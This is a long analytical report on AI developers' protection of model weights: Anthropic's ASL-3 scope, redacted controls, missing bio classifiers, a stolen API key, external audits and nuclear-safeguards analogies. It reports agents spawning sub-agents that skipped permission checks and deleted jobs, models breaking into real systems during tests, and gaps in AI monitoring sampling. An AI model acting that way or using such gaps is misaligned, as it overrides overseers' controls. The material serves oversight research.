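- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider;
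- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet;
- "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

The definition of "sophisticated insider" depends on access, not skill, so the term is misleading. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on the right machine would qualify.

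ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 includes protection against employees with access, whom Anthropic excludes from ASL-3. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 as Anthropic describes it and still fall short of SL3, and even further short of SL4.

Anthropic lists ten security controls and describes each in a sentence or two. These are six of them, with some of the information an outsider would need to judge their strength.

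| Control | What it should do | What an outsider would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down a theft of terabytes and make it easier to notice | The speed limit, and which networks it covers |
| Approval by a second employee | Stop one person or stolen account from getting access alone | Any exceptions |
| Approved software only | Block unknown programs on employees' devices | Whether servers that hold weights have the same rule |
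| Storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter | Whether older copies exist outside it |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | How much a thief could copy in an hour |
| Central monitoring | Collect logs and flag anomalies automatically | Which machines send logs, and how long Anthropic keeps them |

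The other four are hardware security keys, a list of approved devices, separation between networks, and a rule that rejects requests from unapproved network locations.

The missing numbers can matter a great deal. Suppose a model's weights fill 1.9 terabytes, or 15.2 trillion bits. If the network lets out 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy all the weights in about 25 minutes, well within a one-hour session. At 10 megabits a second, copying them would take nearly 18 days, and one session would yield only about 0.2% of them. A company could truthfully describe either rate as a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish its figure, since a thief who knew it could stay just below it. But without the figure, readers know only that Anthropic says it has a limit.

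### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. This led to an argument on the forum LessWrong in November 2025 about whether the company was meeting its own security standard.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams. Copies of the weights sat in cloud companies' data centres, where those companies' staff had physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could extract the weights if executives at one of the companies wanted them. Anthropic staff replied that the company had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025, and that this dealt with the objection.

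Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic's February report includes corporate espionage in the scope of ASL-3 and excludes insiders with access to the relevant systems. A cloud company that spied on its own customer would fit both descriptions, and Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider without specifying who must employ them. The staff's reading is defensible, but it makes the promise much narrower than it sounds, because "corporate espionage" would then leave out three of the largest technology companies in the world, all of which develop AI themselves.

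Neither side could use public evidence to settle the remaining question of whether a cloud company could extract the weights. The answer depends on whether the weights stay encrypted while the model runs, who may open the machines, and whether tampering would set off an alarm. Habryka was reasoning from what physical access usually allows, while the staff were explaining what the policy covered. Settling the question would require examining the machines and the contracts.

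Anthropic has since dropped the lists of required controls that used to define its levels, because it found them too rigid. A similar dispute would be harder to settle today, since an outsider can check a company against a list more easily than against a goal such as "highly protected against most attackers".

### Redactions and reviewers

Citing public safety, Anthropic removed one whole appendix and part of a note on approval by a second employee from the February report. Its second report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not identify which six.

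A reader who relies on any particular control therefore has to allow for a hidden exception. Suppose someone's confidence rests on three of the ten controls, and every combination of six is equally likely to have caveats. The chance that all three are free of them is

C(7,6) / C(10,6) = 7 / 210 ≈ 3%

Some of the caveats may be trivial, but a reader can't tell. A thief would usually start with a caveat on a security control, which is why the caveats matter and also why Anthropic hides them. The company withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring of AI models partly to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

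A reviewer who agrees to keep secrets can get around this problem. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, all the text redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An internal review team answered the same question.

METR also reviewed the part of the February report about whether AI could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. This was not a security review, and the criticisms don't bear on the ten controls, but they do show that an independent reader could be unconvinced by a section of the same report that Anthropic thought was well argued.

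The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, had the power to request an outside review for the August report. It had not done so when the report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the section on whether its models might act against the company's intentions. The review took 24 minutes, and the model had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review was mostly favourable but criticised the complete redaction of one incident, on the grounds that Anthropic could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The model had access to more of the company's internal record than most outsiders will get, but Anthropic had trained it, and the section was about models like itself.

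Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate sections on redactions and external review. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company must now disclose that it has redacted something, and it may split the review of an unredacted report among several reviewers. Splitting the review limits what any one outsider learns, but it could also mean that no reviewer sees enough to notice when two sections of the report contradict each other.

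### Missing filters on the contractor platforms

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan conversations with a model and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. In August 2026, it disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not worked on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers.

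About 50,000 people had used the platforms, producing around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but according to Anthropic, many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level threat. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. Reviewers therefore saw no flagged conversations from these platforms, just as they would have if there had been nothing to flag.

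Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could go back and look. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the users had written:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Of these, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but staff could not read 133 million exchanges themselves, so they would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

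In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it revised its February rating to "low", explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The February declaration was therefore incomplete, and Anthropic did not know it. The declaration could describe the classifiers accurately and still be wrong about the overall risk, because Anthropic had not thought of a place where the classifiers were not running. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

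### The tip about the stolen key

Anthropic learned of a separate flaw in April 2026 from someone outside the company. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a weakness in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models they had no permission to use for their work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had released only to selected organisations.

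The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview could be reached through it without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

The Next Web reported that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. Someone with an API key can query a model but can't download it. There is also no report of anyone taking weights through the platforms with the missing classifiers.

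The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the most worrying use of the key would have been distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one. A competitor could gain some of what the weights contain this way without accessing them, so a log of who had read or copied the weights would not have recorded it.

The 90-minute response shows that Anthropic can act quickly once it knows about a problem, but not that it can find one itself, since an outsider found this one first. In the classifier case, the company was mistaken about how it had set up its own platforms, and in the key case it seems not to have noticed that people were using its models without permission. If a reviewer had asked Anthropic's security staff about either problem in March 2026, they would probably have answered honestly but incorrectly.

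### Other gaps Anthropic found in its own monitoring

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs.

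Anthropic noticed the agents only because of the deleted jobs. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

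Where monitoring exists, it often takes only a sample. In one category of internal traffic, in which models use software tools, Anthropic checks 0.2% of requests with its more thorough monitor. The chance that this monitor looks at even one of an agent's n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^n

This is about 18% for 100 requests and 86% for 1,000. An agent or employee who could do damage with only a few requests would probably escape it. Other monitors cover some traffic more heavily, including every response from the most common coding tools when the model reasons at length.

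These monitors track what AI models do inside the company. They are separate from the logs of access to weights, and a gap in one does not prove a gap in the other. But a weight-access log has to cover agents that run on sensitive clusters, and Anthropic could not fully reconstruct what one such agent had done.

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways around the monitoring and found several that Anthropic had not known about. None was as severe as the weaknesses the company already knew of. At first thezvi took this as good news, but he changed his mind because it meant Anthropic had been operating with worse problems. Both reactions make sense, since the result suggests that Anthropic understood this system better than it had understood its contractor platforms, and that the system was weak.

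In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks at the time, but said more capable models would need more rigour. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. According to thezvi, models had this access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and announced plans for an independent review by METR.

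Anthropic now aims to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The goal is sensible, but setting it implies that the logs do not yet cover everything.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's two main rivals, have also published safety frameworks. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires stronger security for models it rates as highly capable in dangerous areas, and lists the kinds of measures it expects. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for models with particular dangerous abilities.

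Outsiders can learn from these documents what standard a company has set itself, but they can learn much less about whether the company meets it. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because it has disclosed more.

### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said both companies were at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the same rating, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI,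 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put both companies below SL3.

Protection against insiders begins at SL3, so the difference between "at" and "just below" that level matters. A company just below it might be missing one minor measure, or might be unable to stop a determined engineer on its staff from stealing the weights, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

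Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation. Without such access, reviewers can read what a company publishes, interview current and former employees, study past incidents and probe internet-facing systems, but they can't count the copies of the weights, test whether the alarms work, or check whether someone approved each request for access.

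The missing access limits some conclusions more than others. A reviewer can show that a company misses a level by finding one serious weakness, since strength elsewhere does not make up for it, but would have to check every part of the company's defences to show that it has reached a level. An outside review can therefore give good evidence that a company is below SL4, but only weak evidence that it has reached SL3. The missing access could have led RAND to rate Anthropic too low by overlooking a protection, or too high by overlooking a forgotten copy of the weights.

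The reply also doesn't undermine the main finding, because Anthropic had already published much the same thing. In August it stated that no leading AI developer, itself included, could protect its weights against the most capable state attackers. Its exclusion of insiders with access suggests that it does not fully meet SL3 either. These admissions have an advantage over an outsider's estimate because they come from people who can see the systems and gain little by looking vulnerable. Their weakness by comparison is that Anthropic chose what to admit and can leave out a problem it doesn't know about, as it did with the contractor platforms.

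Anthropic has also recommended a higher standard than it meets. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company wants the industry to protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and to aim for SL4. It expects this to get harder because its computing is spreading across more providers, some with weaker security than others, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it makes its models harder to misuse or copy through ordinary access.

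Both companies seem to take the threat seriously. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Hiring may improve their defences in time, but it doesn't help an outsider judge how good those defences are now.

Anthropic's December rating broadly agrees with the company's own account. OpenAI has published less about its failures, so readers assessing its rating have to rely more on the reviewers and on two unnamed people who described their findings to a newspaper.

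## How much access outside reviewers of AI developers get

RAND rated Anthropic's security without seeing the company's internal systems, according to Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI do often let outsiders test new models before release, but these testers mostly study how a model behaves, which requires very different access from auditing how well the company protects the weights.

A behaviour test, or evaluation, examines what a model can and will do, such as whether testers can get it to write working attack code or help with a biological weapon. Even a long evaluation may not reveal how many copies of the model's weights exist. A security audit examines who can reach the weights, whether the alarms work and whether staff follow the rules.

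### What model testers can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters. They also propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
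| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: study the model's internals in full and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

The time testers get with a model before its release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Companies usually set these terms in confidential contracts, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own.

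Even a tester with AL3 access, who can examine every weight, cannot tell from the weights who else has copied them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. A developer might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring but leave its weight storage exposed. A thief who took the weights could then run the model without the safeguards the testers had checked.

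Outsiders check developers' security mostly against general standards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers obtain ISO and SOC 2 certifications, which companies in many industries use. These certifications give some assurance about ordinary controls, but they were not designed to show that a developer could protect its model weights from an attack by a state. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered a developer's company-wide controls or its compliance with its own safety framework.

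### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. Their reports on new models must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require developers to hire any.

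A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outside reviewers have no right to read that text. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The published framework is therefore enforceable, but only if someone discovers the violation.

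New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and must give outside model evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that, under the code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify what any of these requires in practice. They interpret the three standards as matching their own three levels, a link the code does not make.

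The code also requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages its largest risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company chooses who does this work, so an internal department could do all of it.

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A private auditor has no such powers and depends on its contract with the developer for access.

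Outside audits are missing even though lawmakers considered theft. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the two American laws and the European code across four categories of risk, and found that information security was the only one that all of them covered fully. The American laws require developers to describe their security but not to let an outsider verify the description.

### Britain's interrupted access

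Britain's AI Security Institute has examined more models than most outside testers. By RUSI's count, it assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. But it has no legal power to demand access, and in September 2026 it lost early access to some of the most important models.

Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. The company had never bypassed the institute before (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier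 model (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports.

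By 11 October, the models released on 22 September had been public for nearly three weeks. Testers can still examine a model after its release, but the public version may have safeguards that hide what it could do without them, and any warning would come too late to delay the release.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten critical gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of safety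 claims.

The dispute was about testing models, and restoring access did not let the institute inspect how any developer secured its model weights. But a security auditor under a voluntary agreement could lose access in a similar way. The developer could end the agreement, and a government could press it to do so even if the developer and the auditor both wanted to continue.

### Four levels of assurance

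Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from Charnock and colleagues' levels for model tests and from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Many of them work for organisations that test AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing more of this work, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

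| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, an organisation chart, written statements and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
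| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, short-notice inspections and several separately chosen audit teams | Very little, apart from unknown methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

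Suppose a developer says that nobody can open the weights without a second employee's approval. At AAL-1, auditors might read the policy and a signed statement that staff follow it. At AAL-2, they could interview the people who give approvals and check some of the records against the policy. At AAL-3, they could examine every system that holds weights and watch for changes over several years. At AAL-4, they would also consider whether the company had rigged the approval system to deceive them.

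Whether auditors see a sample or have full access can change what they find. If 40 systems hold weights and one of them lacks the approval rule, auditors who pick ten at random have a 25% chance of including it, but the chance may be zero if the company picks the ten. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to catch negligence and basic security failures, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in systems outside the sample.

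AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 would add little to what outsiders know about how secure model weights are, because it focuses on one AI system and relies heavily on the company's own statements.

A January 2026 paper rated AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) as at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 as infeasible. Both would need technology and organisations that are not ready. At AAL-3, auditors would need an account of how the company used its computing power, with cryptographic evidence that nobody had altered it, to rule out large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 would also require ways to verify the chips themselves, including destroying some to look for tampering. There are few qualified auditors, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

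Brundage and colleagues thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though they marked the last two dates as uncertain. Money is probably not the main obstacle for a leading developer, since even a few million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a single leading model.

### The reviewer as a route to theft

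Developers have a good reason to hesitate to give auditors full access. An auditor who can see everything becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal the developer's information, and the auditor's employer may have weaker security than the developer. The notes from a security audit would also list the company's weak points in one place, which would save an attacker months of work.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out these dangers for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Their framework has seven categories of risk:

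- theft of the model itself;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen or misused login credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The framework rates these risks for six types of access, from making ordinary queries to working with the model's internals and the computers it runs on. It assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. The framework covers tests of closed models by private evaluators and independent researchers, but not by government regulators. A company-wide security audit would need more than the framework provides, but most of the same risks would apply.

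Model testers can learn more than they were meant to. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its architecture. A tester who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Outside partners had already caused trouble at Anthropic, through the contractors' stolen key and the faulty test environment. None of these partners was auditing Anthropic's security. The cases support the developers' worry about third parties in general, but they also show that developers accept the risk when they need the work done.

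It is therefore fair to compare a few auditors with all the other people a developer already trusts. Tens of thousands of contractors used Anthropic's rating platforms, and cloud companies keep copies of its weights. A few vetted auditors reading records in a locked room would add little to the risk of someone copying the weights, because they would not need access to them. They would add more to the risk of someone learning how the defences work, so audit protections should concentrate on that.

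### Who controls the summarising tool

Many of the protections for sensitive material are ordinary. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies considering a merger already use such "clean teams" to study each other's secrets. Auditors could also work on monitored devices that the developer issues, or divide the audit so that no one person sees all of it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file a reviewer opens.

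Like managed access in nuclear inspections, these measures are meant to protect secrets while still letting reviewers get the answers they need. Some newer ones rely on software. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out a secure computing environment in which a developer and an evaluator can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

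Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. This could help a great deal, since no human team can read all of a large developer's records. But if the developer controls the tool, the result may be little better than a summary by the developer's own staff.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone bypassed the second-approval rule last year. The developer has an AI model search 10,000 access records for "significant exceptions", with instructions that a bypass is not significant if a manager approved it the next day. The model's report could then correctly list no significant exceptions, and the auditor would not learn about the bypasses.

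The auditor should therefore write the instructions and choose the model, or at least approve both. The developer could run the tool inside its own network and check the output for secrets before releasing it, as long as it told the auditor what kind of information it had removed. The developer should not see the auditor's questions in advance, because they would reveal what the auditor suspected. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, might be a good choice because the auditor could test it beforehand and the developer would not have to let a competitor's service read its records.

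Someone also has to check the summary against the originals. If the tool misreported 5% of the 10,000 records, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If it misreported only one record, the chance would be 0.5%, and that record might be the one showing the theft. Random checks can show that a tool is generally reliable, but they can't rule out an error in a single important record.

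The tool also can't summarise records that the developer never gave it. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for omissions by drawing random samples from the logs, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting employees who report concealment. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may.

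### Reviews that start with the company's own work

Developers have proposed lighter forms of outside review. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's member companies, which build advanced models. In what it calls a confirmatory assessment, an outsider checks work the developer has already done. The outsider may repeat a test, examine whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, or follow the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion.

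This kind of review can find faults, as METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research did. It costs less than a full audit because the reviewer does not have to design every test from scratch. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's own argument can easily miss a system that the argument leaves out. The forum's report excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance, so judging its approach as a complete security audit would be unfair.

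A developer could also set up an internal audit department, which reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the surrounding systems cover weight protection, access controls, logging and incident response. They need fewer AI specialists than audits of models, and their results stay valid longer because these controls change more slowly than models do.

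Internal auditors should in principle have access to everything, including logs, source code and the staff who run the systems. They might find a fault like Anthropic's missing classifiers, because they could check whether the safeguards were running on each platform instead of relying on someone's account of the settings. But they would still need to know to include the contractor platforms in their checks.

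Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit insufficient on its own because the auditors work for the company. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this problem, since the company usually chooses and pays the firm, which may hope for more work. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different degrees of access. This lets the company keep its most sensitive records with permanent staff, but those staff then decide what the specialists see. Outside auditors would depend less on that decision if they could choose some of the internal checks and repeat them.

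## Applying the safeguards record to logs of access to model weights

Several researchers have compared nuclear safeguards with the verification of AI, but most focused on whether states could trust each other to limit the training of large models and paid much less attention to the theft of model weights.

### The comparison so far

Baker compared nuclear and AI verification in detail in 2023, mostly while working as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying one kind of AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. In both fields, verifiers have to protect secrets, check companies as well as governments, and deal with equipment that has both harmless and dangerous uses. They can also keep accounts of something physical, uranium in nuclear verification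 and specialised chips in AI. Baker concentrated on chips because data and algorithms are harder to track.

Two of the differences Baker listed matter for model weights. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find afterwards, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to judge compliance from limited access to software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. To test correctness, a verifier would check that data centres had trained and run the models they reported. To test completeness, the verifier would look for unexplained computing time in known data centres and for hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent ways to make these checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network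 between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Many of the technical methods have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, sorted by how much cooperation they need. A government can study satellite pictures and customs data without the other side's permission, but it would need permission to inspect an AI developer through interviews, document audits and perhaps a code review. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that physical access to data centres could often substitute for technology that is not ready. They add that many of the same methods would work for a government regulating its own companies.

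In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and rates their feasibility. A shared database of public information about AI rates high because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by developers rate medium, and itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre rate low because no central body can demand them. These lists would not show who had read the model weights, even if they were complete and accurate.

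Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025) comes closest to addressing weight security. Brundage imagines inspectors who make sure that chips don't go missing from data centres and that nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives, but does not explain how they would check for the drives.

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Many people have dismissed the idea of an international AI inspectorate. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that states created the IAEA after the bombings of 1945 had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. The IAEA also can't punish anyone and depends on powerful states to do so, but those states may change their minds or protect an ally. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia backed Syria when other states wanted the Security Council to act on Syria's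 breach of the chemical weapons ban.

Brundage supports the idea but thinks the war in Iran exposed its limits. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in June 2025, but the country was bombed anyway. Brundage also thinks inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but would find it much harder to track the largest thousand or to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

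Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical too. He told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that it is almost impossible to keep track of what is happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, let alone govern it all together. He would prefer to work with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees.

So far, governments have only asked for international oversight. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, the head of the United Nations asked for a framework within a year for managing AI risks (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

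Most of these objections concern a world body that polices states. An auditor of one company's security doesn't need governments to agree about the risk of catastrophe, because the company has already publicly promised to protect its weights. Grossi's alternative, working with companies, is quite close to such an audit.

Two of the objections do apply to an audit of access logs. The first is that an auditor has no more power to punish than the IAEA, so a bad finding matters only if customers, investors or a regulator act on it. The second is speed. Brundage warns that a dangerous change in AI might take hours or even seconds, and a thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in under half an hour, while the IAEA allows itself a month to detect missing plutonium. No audit can give a warning in time to stop a theft of weights, so the developer has to rely on its own alarms, and the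 auditor has to check whether they work.

### Copying leaves no shortage

The material balance is the core of nuclear accounting, and it fails completely for weights. Imagine a developer that keeps accounts of its copies of a model the way a plant keeps accounts of plutonium:

copies missing = copies at the start + copies made − copies deleted − copies found

The developer starts the year with 12 copies, makes 3, deletes 2 and finds 13, so none are missing. If a thief made and took another copy, the developer would still find 13 and the balance would still be zero. The stolen copy could also be inconspicuous, since all the weights of a 1.9-terabyte model could fit on a two-terabyte drive, for which Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90.

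A gap in the log of access to model weights is worse than a broken seal on a can of plutonium, because inspectors can measure the plutonium again to see whether any is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals intact, so a reviewer who examines them after the gap can't tell whether someone copied them. As with Iran's centrifuge rotors, a later check can't replace the missing record.

Auditors could try to balance the outgoing data instead. The developer would measure everything that leaves a data centre, subtract the traffic it can explain and investigate the rest. Suppose the data centre sends out 500 terabytes a day and the developer can explain this to within 1%. The unexplained part could be as large as 5 terabytes, enough to hide the theft of a 1.9-terabyte model in one day.

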